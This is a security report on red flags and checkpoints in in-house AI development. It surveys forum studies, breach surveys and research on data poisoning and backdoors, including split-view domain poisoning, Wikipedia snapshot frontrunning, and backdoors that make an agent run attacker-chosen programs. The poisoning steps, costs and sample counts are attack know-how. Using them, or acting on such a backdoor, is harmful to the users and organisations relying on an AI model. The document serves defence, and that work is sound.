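# Security Red Flags and Checkpoints in In-House AI Development

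## What does an organisation build when it builds its own AI system?

An in-house AI system is one that an organisation trains, fine-tunes or assembles itself, even if the underlying model comes from someone else. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs the function on examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The system also includes data, software libraries, computing hardware and usually some rented services. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, treats each of these parts as a possible way in for an attacker. The parts that come from outside the organisation make up the system's supply chain.

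Security reviewers of in-house AI projects look for red flags, which are observable signs, such as a dataset with no recorded source, that a project probably has a weakness. They also set checkpoints, where work stops until a named person has checked specified evidence. The relevant red flags and the right places for checkpoints depend on which components the organisation actually has.

### Four kinds of project

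The most demanding project is training a model from scratch. The organisation gathers all the training data, chooses the model's design and produces the weights itself. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) ranks projects by how much the customer owns, and puts this kind at the top, with the organisation owning "every aspect of the model". That slightly overstates the organisation's ownership, because such a project still relies on other people's libraries, usually runs on other people's machines, and often uses data from public sources.

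Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It often starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, describes a typical case in which a mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model and trains it on additional data to detect fraudulent payments.

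Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, a program searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, along with the question. The search often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. ETSI gives the hypothetical example of a law firm that connects a language model to its confidential casework this way. The firm can withdraw a document by deleting it from the store and the index. For data used in training, however, AWS warns that the only fully effective way to remove it is to delete it from the training set and train a new version of the model.

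In the remaining kind, the organisation builds an application that sends text through an application programming interface (API) to a model running on a provider's machines. A hospital chatbot that books appointments might work like this. If the organisation also connects the model to tools that let it run code or send requests, the result is an agent.

| Kind of project | What the organisation controls | What others control |
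|---|---|---|
| Training from nothing | Training data, model design, weights, tests, release | Libraries, rented hardware, the content of any public data |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Fine-tuning data, the new weights, tests, release | The original training data and how the original weights came about; libraries |
| Adding retrieval | The documents, the search index, the rules on who may search what | The model's training, and its operation too if a provider runs it |
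| Application or agent over an API | Standing instructions to the model, tools and their permissions, user accounts, its own logs | Weights, the provider's machines and logs, the timing of changes to the model |

Projects often combine these. In an invented example, a regional insurer downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 past claims to sort new claims into routine payments, claims that need more documents and claims for an investigator. The insurer then adds retrieval over its policy documents so that staff can ask what a policy covers. It trains the model on rented cloud machines.

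An organisation like this insurer counts as both "developer" and "system operator" under the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). When one company buys a system from another, these roles belong to separate parties, and the buyer has a reason to ask for evidence. In-house, the handover takes place between colleagues, or within one person's working day, and people can easily skip asking for evidence.

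### From purpose to update

Published schemes divide development differently, but the work runs in much the same order. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, uses six stages, while ETSI uses five, ending with disposal.

**Purpose.** The organisation decides what the system is for and what kind of project will serve. ETSI requires a documented assessment of the business problem and the security risks, and calls for the discussion to include the data custodian, who controls the data's permissions and integrity. At this stage, storage holds only a few documents, which managers, developers and the custodian can access. They contain little worth stealing, but they determine what confidential information the later stages will handle. If the insurer decides now that sorting claims does not require medical notes, those notes stay out of every later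 copy of the data.

**Collecting data.** An engineer exports the 20,000 claims, removes or masks some fields and labels each claim with the category it should have received. Storage now holds the raw export, the cleaned version, the labels and, if the team is careful, the provenance, which is a record of where the data came from and what has happened to it since. Database administrators, data engineers and labellers can access these files, and the labellers may be contractors. NCSC-NZ notes that training data is often stored in one place for efficient reading during training, which also makes it easier to steal. ETSI allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments, which are machines and accounts that technical controls separate from the rest.

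**Training.** The team adds the downloaded model, the training code, libraries and settings. The training run produces snapshots of the partly trained model and, at the end, the new weights. Both data scientists and programs have access to all this. The training pipeline, an automated chain of steps from raw data to finished model, needs its own credential (a password, key or token) to read the claims and save the weights. In a draft on predictive systems, the US standards institute NIST (2026) suggests that organisations give each pipeline and service its own unshared identity and limit its access to particular datasets, models and machines. This applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs.

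**Testing.** An evaluation is a structured test of what the system does, including under attack. The insurer runs the model on claims it held back from training and compares the results with the correct answers. The test claims are as confidential as the training claims. The results also need protection, because a list of known failures would help an attacker. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the British and American cyber security agencies (UK NCSC and CISA), includes such assessments among the assets to protect. Access widens again if the insurer follows ETSI and brings in independent security testers.

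**Release.** The organisation copies the model, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the index of policy documents to the machines that staff use. Every claims handler can now put questions to the model, and operators can reconfigure it. The system also keeps logs of questions and answers, which the UK NCSC and CISA tell organisations to treat as sensitive data. AWS explains that a model does not apply access control, either to data inside it or to data in its input. If the search fetches a confidential board paper for a junior handler, the model will use it in the answer, so the surrounding software has to check the handler's permissions before the text reaches the model.

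**Updating.** Handlers correct claims that the model sorted wrongly, and the corrections become new training data. This lets people who can't edit the insurer's code change how its system behaves. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it afresh. Deciding what counts as major is hard, because NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Old versions also accumulate in storage, and the insurer needs some of them. ETSI recommends backups of the latest clean dataset and model, so that a team can return to a known good state after an attack. But each backup of the dataset is another copy of the claims, which someone has to delete when the insurer retires the system.

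### Three differences from ordinary software

Most threats to ordinary software also apply to AI systems built in-house, as do most of the defences against them. But three differences change how a reviewer works.

*Data shapes behaviour as code does.* In a conventional claims program, a programmer writes a rule to refer any claim above a certain sum to an investigator. The insurer's fine-tuned model has no such rule and instead learns from what handlers did with 20,000 earlier claims, including their mistakes. Models "learn their decision logic from data", according to the NSA, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. NIST has written that AI development blurs the "traditional boundaries between system code and system data" (Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Many organisations require a second engineer to approve a code change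 but let anyone with access to the folder edit a spreadsheet of labels. Changes to a model's training labels deserve the same approval as changes to code.

*A model file may contain a program.* Weights are only numbers, but developers save them in a serialised model file, and some file formats can also carry instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. UK NCSC and CISA therefore advise organisations to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. A data scientist who thinks the download contains only numbers will not think to do this.

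*Reading the source code does not show how a model will behave.* In ordinary software, a patient reviewer can find the line that sends a claim to an investigator. The code that runs the insurer's model contains nothing about claims. It only does arithmetic, and it would run a sabotaged model in the same way. A model with a backdoor acts normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and no line of code reveals the trigger. *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast episode from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says that nobody can check a model for malware by looking at its weights, because malicious code only shows itself on execution. That is about right for behaviour the model has learned, but too strong for code stored alongside the weights in the model file. Scanners can search for such code, although NCSC-NZ cautions that their effectiveness can be hard to verify.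 For learned behaviour, reviewers have to rely on tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and on knowing where the model and its data came from.

### What security protects

Security specialists sort harms under three headings. **Confidentiality** means that only people with permission can read information. The insurer loses it if an outsider's questions get the model to reproduce a claimant's details from the training data. **Integrity** means that data and systems change only in ways the organisation has authorised. It fails if someone relabels a batch of fraudulent claims as routine before training, and the model learns to approve similar ones. **Availability** means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker can prevent this without reading or altering anything, by flooding the model with so many queries that handlers cannot get an answer.

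### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools for protecting integrity are used at nearly every stage. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter in one of the insurer's 20,000 claims gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching SHA-256 hash. The publisher of a model posts its hash, and whoever downloads the model recalculates the hash and checks that the two match.

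The comparison is worth little if the hash sits on the same website as the file, since an intruder who can swap one can swap both. A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the traditional check for models. The signer lists the model's files in a manifest, calculates the manifest's hash and encrypts that hash with the private key. The recipient decrypts it with the public key and compares it with a freshly calculated hash of the manifest. A match shows that the holder of the private key signed this manifest and that it has not changed since. The recipient still has to confirm through a trusted source that the key belongs to the right person, and the signer has to keep the private key from being stolen.

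Signing matters most where files change hands. OpenSSF, which maintains a common method for signing models, notes that the team that trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) is generally not the team that uses it. NVIDIA has used this method since March 2025 to sign the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Inside an organisation, NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset also sign the revision, which leaves a record of who changed what. Australia's cyber security centre, ACSC (2023), advises developers to hash or sign weights and datasets as soon as training ends, because neither hashing nor signing can detect changes made beforehand.

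Both tools show that a file is unchanged since someone marked it, but not that it was safe to begin with. NCSC-NZ notes that checking a dataset this way compares a copy with its source and misses anything done to the data before publication. HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in model scanning, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which customers installed software updates that contained a backdoor and carried the maker's valid signature. The insurer would have the same problem if someone altered 200 of its 20,000 claims on Monday and the team calculated the hash on Tuesday, because every later check would pass.

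## Which weaknesses are reported most often?

There is no complete register of security failures in AI systems built in-house. Evidence about which weaknesses are common comes mainly from developers' public posts about open-source AI projects and from surveys in which organisations describe their own breaches. Both sources include only problems that somebody noticed and was willing to mention.

### Developers' public posts

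*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study for the software engineering conference ICSE, draws on posts from Hugging Face, where people publish models and datasets, and GitHub, which hosts code. The researchers started with 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one like, and followed links in the models' descriptions to the matching GitHub projects. After removing posts by automated accounts, they had about 2.2 million discussions.

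A search for words such as "vulnerability", "security" and "CVE" found only about 1% of these posts. Developers often describe a security problem without using any such word, so the team labelled 723 of the matching posts by hand and used them to fine-tune distilBERT, a small language model, to recognise security discussions. The classifier then marked 312,423 of the remaining posts as security-related. Adding the 445 that the team had confirmed by hand gave 312,868 discussions, or 14% of everything gathered.

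The researchers then drew 753 posts at random, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, and spent about 304 working hours coding them. One author labelled the issues and any proposed solutions in each post, a second reviewed the labels, and all three discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. System and software issues came up 945 times, external tool issues 339 times, model issues 164 times and data issues 77 times. Posts contained about two issues on average.

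| Theme | Problem | Occurrences | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Components that do not work together | 325 | 34.5% |
| | Flaws that let outsiders run code, and similar coding faults | 229 | 22.6% |
| | Unsafe deployment and settings | 182 | 21.7% |
| | Memory and resource faults | 162 | 17.9% |
| | Insecure communication | 47 | 6.2% |
| External tools | Vulnerable or untrusted software packages | 201 | 24.0% |
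| | Outside services and access to them | 138 | 16.9% |
| Model | Harmful or uncontrolled output | 101 | 10.8% |
| | Manipulated inputs and prompts | 63 | 7.6% |
| Data | Exposure of data | 48 | 6.0% |
| | Corrupted or altered data | 29 | 3.7% |

Many of these weaknesses are familiar from ordinary software security. In one of the deployment cases, a developer warned that users had exposed more than 1,000 copies of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, to the public internet by using a start-up option they didn't understand.

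Unsafe loading of model files that can contain code accounts for 85 occurrences. Developers repeatedly warned each other about pickle, which saves Python objects in files that can contain code, and recommended safetensors, which stores the weights without code.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded 369 solutions for system and software, 289 for external tools, 33 for models and 6 for data, counting suggestions as well as finished fixes. The data solutions either removed identifying details from text before training or added filters to stop a model from revealing sensitive information. Both kinds protect confidentiality, but neither would detect tampering with the training data. Developers rarely discussed the defences that academic researchers have proposed for models and data.

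### Problems with the counts

Compatibility faults are the largest category, with 325 occurrences. Nguyen and colleagues include them because they count any deliberate or accidental condition that undermines confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most organisations would send a crash caused by mismatched libraries to technical support, but it counts here because it makes a system unavailable. Without compatibility faults, system and software still leads with 620 occurrences, but the top individual problem depends on the measure. Coding faults have the most occurrences, while vulnerable or untrusted packages appear in the largest share of posts.

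The classifier also made mistakes. While drawing their sample, the researchers discarded 116 false alarms, 13.3% of the posts they checked. One was about analysing malware logs, and another was a plan to add a login feature. The theme counts exclude these posts, but the headline total of 312,868 discussions includes them. If the same error rate holds throughout, roughly 40,000 of those discussions aren't about a security problem. It is harder to judge how many security discussions the classifier missed. The classifier scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but only 18 of the 100 posts in that test were about security, so a few different posts could have changed the score noticeably.

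The sample also overrepresents Hugging Face, which supplied under 3% of the collection but nearly half of the coded posts. The coded posts from each website are a fair sample of that site, but together they are not a fair sample of the whole collection. Since people on Hugging Face mostly discuss models, the combined counts probably overstate the share of model and data problems, if anything.

The team could link only 320 of the discussions, about one in a thousand, to a CVE number, the official identifier for a publicly known software vulnerability. They take this as evidence that developers' forums reveal many problems that formal tracking misses. That is probably true, but the gap makes the number of missed problems look larger than it is, because a CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product. A shortage of memory or a user's careless setting would not normally receive one, however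 serious the result.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only open-source projects and caution that their findings may not apply to closed models. The insurer from the earlier example uses the same libraries and file formats as everybody else, so the figures for packages and file loading are probably relevant to it. But if one of its engineers left 20,000 claims in a publicly readable storage folder, a study of open-source projects would miss it because nobody would discuss it on GitHub.

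People also don't post about problems they haven't noticed. Most of the data faults in the sample were visible, such as a downloaded dataset full of links to phishing sites, or a fine-tuned model that inserted unwanted web links into its answers. Data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change a model's behaviour, works best when nothing looks wrong. The 29 occurrences of corrupted or altered data are therefore very weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. Some researchers avoid relying on what people notice by scanning model repositories or public code for malicious files and leaked credentials, but scans find only problems that leave a recognisable trace.

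### What organisations say about their breaches

Surveys cover the private companies that the forums miss. The most detailed is an annual study for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a data breach. IBM sponsors the study and analyses and publishes the results. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announced the latest results, from 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and misconfigured cloud services that ran AI work.

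Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the full report, gives the exact share as 21%. That is about 126 organisations, so the figure for each leading cause is based on around 34. The 21% is a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach, not of all organisations that use AI.

The figure may not reflect a real rise from the year before. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organisations reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach, and another 8% were unsure. If all of those had had such an incident, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year and does not select them at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the change. According to the 2025 report, the selection probably favoured organisations with more mature security,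 and nobody tested whether those that declined to take part were different.

The ranking of causes depends partly on which categories the researchers use. In 2025 the published list had five:

- supply chain compromise, including applications, APIs and plug-ins (30%)
- model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers (24%)
- evasion, where someone crafts an input that the model misjudges (21%)
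- prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads (17%)
- data poisoning (15%)

Cloud misconfiguration was not on that list, but a year later it shared first place. The 15% for poisoning is about 12 organisations, and IBM does not explain how those organisations established that poisoning had occurred. The study also covers only events that put confidential records at risk, so it could leave out a case where somebody altered the insurer's training labels and the model then approved fraudulent claims, even if the company lost a great deal of money.

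In the 2025 report, 26% of the organisations with an AI incident traced it to a model trained in-house, 26% to an open-source model, 29% to software that a vendor ran as an online service, and 19% to vendor software on the organisation's own machines. The in-house figure represents about 20 organisations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar incident rates for open-source and vendor AI in the newer study, and suggests that the choice between building and buying is not the core problem. Shares of incidents like those from 2025 can't support that conclusion on their own. If far fewer organisations train models than subscribe to AI services, equal shares of incidents would mean that in-house training is the riskier choice.

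Other surveys report very different totals. Tenable, which makes the Nessus vulnerability scanner, says in *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) that it commissioned one of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the results as *The State of Cloud and AI Security 2025* (2025). HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed security leaders about breaches in the past year. Mitchell (2026), in *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk*, covered a survey by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring.

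| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations with a data breach | AI security incident that led to a breach | 13%, and 8% unsure |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations with a data breach | Breach targeting AI models or applications | 21% |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Tenable, 2025 | 1,025 IT and security professionals | Any AI-related breach so far, among organisations running AI | 34% |
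| HiddenLayer, 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | Not knowing whether an AI breach occurred in the past 12 months | 31% |
| ExtraHop, 2026 | Over 1,800 leaders at organisations with more than 1,000 staff | Security incidents, data exposures or near misses | 85% |

Much of the spread comes from the surveys' wording. A near miss is not a breach, and pasting a customer list into a chatbot may count as a data exposure in one survey and not be counted at all in another. The rate also depends on which respondents are included. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents* (2025) reports that 55% of respondents to the Tenable survey worked for organisations that used AI in a business workflow. If the 34% breach rate applies only to that group, it comes to about 19% of everyone surveyed.

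The sponsors also sell products that address the weaknesses their surveys highlight. Tenable sells products that find software vulnerabilities, and the most common cause in its survey was the exploitation of such vulnerabilities (21%), just ahead of flaws in AI models (19%) and insiders (18%). HiddenLayer's respondents most often blamed malware in public model and code repositories (35%), the kind of threat that its model scanners look for. IBM sells identity and access products, and it emphasises that 92% of organisations with an AI breach in 2026 lacked proper access controls for AI. A sponsor can influence which questions interviewers ask, which causes they offer as answers and which results reach the press release, though nothing suggests that anyone falsified answers.

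The 92% is weaker evidence than it appears. IBM reports that only 40% of all the organisations in the study applied access controls to AI models and data, so most of those with AI breaches would probably have lacked them even if controls made no difference. People whose AI system has just leaked data are also unlikely to describe its controls as proper.

A survey independent of vendors would be a useful check on their numbers. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, commissioned by Britain's science and technology department and the Home Office, found that 43% of businesses had reported a breach or attack of any kind in the previous 12 months. Fieldwork ran from August to December 2025. The true share is probably higher because organisations can report only the incidents they identified, as NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* points out.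 A summary of the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* for firms in Northern Ireland reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had security measures for it. These figures suggest widespread exposure but don't give a rate of AI breaches to compare with the vendors' numbers.

### Frequency of reports and probability of harm

Despite their different flaws, the forum posts and the surveys broadly agree that people report ordinary weaknesses around the model more often than attacks on the model itself. Unsafe settings, outdated packages and exposed connections are near the top in both. This makes the ranking of *reports* fairly believable. Turning it into a ranking of *risks* is another matter, because the number of reports about a weakness depends on several quantities multiplied together:

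reports = projects exposed × share affected × share where someone notices × share where someone reports it

A weakness that is easy to notice can be reported far more often than an equally common one that is hard to notice. Suppose that 1,000 organisations fine-tune a model, and that 100 have a faulty library and another 100 have poisoned data. All 100 with the faulty library notice it because the program crashes, and 50 post about it. Only two of those with poisoned data notice it, and one posts, so the faulty library is reported fifty times as often. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Nobody knows how many in-house AI projects exist, since most are private.

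Changes over time have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that security reports on Hugging Face rose almost tenfold, from 487 in 2022 to 4,773 in 2024, and describe the overall growth as exponential. But Hugging Face introduced its discussion pages only in late 2022, and the number of AI projects was growing quickly. Popularity affects the counts too. Google's gemma-2b model, on which developers had built more than 23,000 others, had 80 discussions of all kinds, while one fine-tuned variant had three. This is probably because more people were looking at the original, so the lower count doesn't show that the variant was safer.

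Frequency also does not measure severity. In the 2026 IBM study, breaches through connected applications, APIs and plug-ins were among the most common AI incidents, but their average cost, $4.37 million, was the lowest of the six types that Emerging Europe lists. Model inversion had the highest, at $6.07 million. Both averages are based on small groups and estimated costs, so the exact difference is not very reliable.

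The reports give the insurer a reasonable guide to where to look first. Unsafe file formats, old packages and open cloud settings are common, and engineers can check for them quickly. But the small number of reports about altered data is not evidence that the insurer's 20,000 claims are sound.

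## Where did the training data come from, and could someone have tampered with it?

To poison a model, an attacker has to get altered records into its training data. Reviewers can rarely spot these records by reading them, so they start with each dataset's history: who supplied it, who labelled it and who has been able to change it since. Five red flags suggest that nobody in the project could answer those questions.

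| Red flag | What can go wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded source or licence | Nobody can compare the data with an original, or tell whether the organisation may use it | Supplier, date, version, collection method and licence |
| A dataset that is only a list of web addresses | The pages may have changed since the publisher looked at them | A hash for each item, and a count of items that failed the check |
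| Labels from a contractor nobody has vetted | A labeller can mark chosen records wrongly | The labeller's identity for each record, and second labels for a sample |
| No record of edits | Nobody can tell when a change happened, or undo it | A signed history of versions |
| User feedback that flows straight into retraining | Any user can add training data | A holding area, and a review before use |

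NSA counts missing metadata, the description of a dataset's structure, purpose and collection, as a data security risk in its own right, though most projects with these flags are careless rather than compromised. It recommends checking that the metadata is complete and consistent before training. It also tells organisations to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data and to retest the model whenever they add new feedback. At the insurer, a claims handler working with a dishonest repair garage could "correct" the labels on that garage's claims to "routine" every week. If those corrections went straight into retraining, the next model would learn to treat the garage's claims as routine.

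### How web data changes before training

Many of the largest image datasets contain no images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the pictures, so they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between the publisher's visit and the user's download. They called the attack split-view poisoning:

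1. The publisher collects an image and adds its address and caption to the list.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and it expires.
3. The attacker buys the name and puts a different image at the old address.
4. An organisation downloads the dataset and receives the attacker's image with the original caption.

At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To measure the effect without harming anyone, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. Their attempts to make the model misclassify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time. New datasets are vulnerable too. The publisher of COYO-700M took almost a year to assemble its list of images, and some of the domains hosting them had expired by the day it came out. Buying the expired domains behind 0.1% of the images would have cost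 $1,000 that day.

Stored hashes stop this attack. The publisher calculates a hash of each image when collecting it, and the user's download program discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets in the study added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The check also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a replacement image that still matches.

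The same researchers described a second attack, frontrunning, which targets collections that a publisher copies at known times. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but many AI developers train on snapshots of the site, and a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page at the moment of copying. English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when a given article's turn would come:

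predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

Most predictions of when the snapshot would capture an article were right to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers took more than an hour to make about 32% of corrections, long enough for a well-timed edit to get into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, although they made no edits themselves and acknowledged that the site's limits on rapid editing would reduce the figure.

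Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the altered article is already in the snapshot when the publisher calculates the hash. Wikipedia could instead make the timing harder to predict by copying articles in random order, or it could hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted volunteers make in the meantime. The researchers calculated that extending this wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Subtle edits that look correct to a human reader would still get through.

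An attacker may not need to buy a domain or time an edit at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the comment boxes on ordinary web pages. They combined three estimates, using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the quality filters ≈ 0.13%

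At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the finished dataset, which is feasible with automated tools. The rate may be too high, since the team simulated the comments and some websites block automated posting. It also comes from a single set of filters. The insurer doesn't collect web pages itself, but whoever trained the open-weight model it downloaded probably did.

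### The number of poisoned records an attacker needs

The target of 250 pages comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard recipe uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models get more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

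Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it without any further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

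Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. The same 250 records make up very different percentages of different datasets:

- 250 ÷ 20,000 insurance claims = 1.25%
- 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 web documents = 0.000025%

The experiment suggests that a few hundred tampered documents could be enough in either the insurer's collection or the billion-document one, so a huge dataset offers much less protection than its size implies. If the attack's success depended on the percentage of tampered documents, matching 250 in the insurer's collection would take 12.5 million in the larger one.

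The insurer is fine-tuning, however, and that may take fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. A backdoor worked reliably in a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 23 poisoned examples, and in a 7-billion-parameter model after 15. Fifteen examples were 2.7% of that training set but would be 0.075% of the insurer's 20,000 claims. The study doesn't establish that 15 would be enough in a set that large, but it suggests that 250 is a poor safety threshold.

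### Objections and later experiments

Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises two more objections: writing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic has said that the main obstacle for attackers was always getting their text into the training data, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

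A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), answered some of these questions. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which a user at that company might type without help from the attacker. After the clean training, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests, and it scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on ability tests.

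The form of the poisoned text mattered a great deal. Sample conversations showing the malicious response achieved only 3.2%. The 92.7% came from documents, such as technical notes and forum answers, stating that a certain kind of path calls for a certain command. This makes poisoned data harder to filter, because ordinary prose is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

But 0.1% of that training text was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests. They tested this in a single training run, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. That trigger had been much weaker than the file path from the start, so the path might work better at low numbers. For now, there is good evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but poor evidence that they can plant one that causes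 a harmful action and survives the full training process.

Whether the poison survives also depends on what the attacker is trying to teach the model. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models lost more of the bias, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment larger models kept more of the backdoor.

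General damage to a model follows a different rule from backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a growing share of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are numbers that vary with the model and the length of training. Since the share matters here, somebody who wants to make a model worse at everything has to control much more data than somebody planting a backdoor. The insurer would also have a fair chance of noticing a general decline when it tests the model on claims it held back.

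Confirmed attacks are much harder to find than experiments. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one suspicious case, which turned out to be a speculator showing advertisements. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations fell victim, but they don't name the organisations. They cite NSA's guide for the first claim, but it explains the methods and doesn't name any victims either. The few poisoning cases in the IBM survey are just as hard to verify. But an attack needs so few records that an organisation can't safely assume it would have noticed the tampering.

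### Source records and licences

Reviewers can check where data came from if the team has kept a record. NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones. If an engineer crops an image or corrects a label, they add the new version as a separate entry with a note of the change. When a problem appears later, the team can find every record from the same person or supplier. But the ledger doesn't show whether a correction was honest, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it for data that arrived years ago.

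For outside data, NSA suggests asking the supplier for a formal certificate that the dataset contains no known compromised data. The certificate has limited value because it covers only known problems, so a supplier who has never looked for poisoning can sign it in good faith.

A reviewer can use the same documentation to check usage rights, by listing every dataset, finding its licence at the original source and comparing the terms with the planned use. The original source matters because publishers often build datasets from parts of older ones, and the licence on a collection may not cover every item in it. For example, permission to use a list of web addresses doesn't automatically cover the pictures at those addresses. A team that didn't record a dataset's licence may not have recorded its version or supplier either, though a missing licence isn't evidence of tampering.

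### File lists and quarantine

A signed list of files and their hashes makes it possible to detect changes to data between one stage and the next. Before each training run, a program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. The NSA advises organisations to abort the run if the check on the data store fails, and then audit the whole store for changes. The insurer could sign one list when the claims leave its main database, another after cleaning and a third after labelling. A reviewer could then check which recorded step explains each difference between the lists. Hashes can't reveal changes made before they were first calculated, so the insurer should sign the first list as early as possible.

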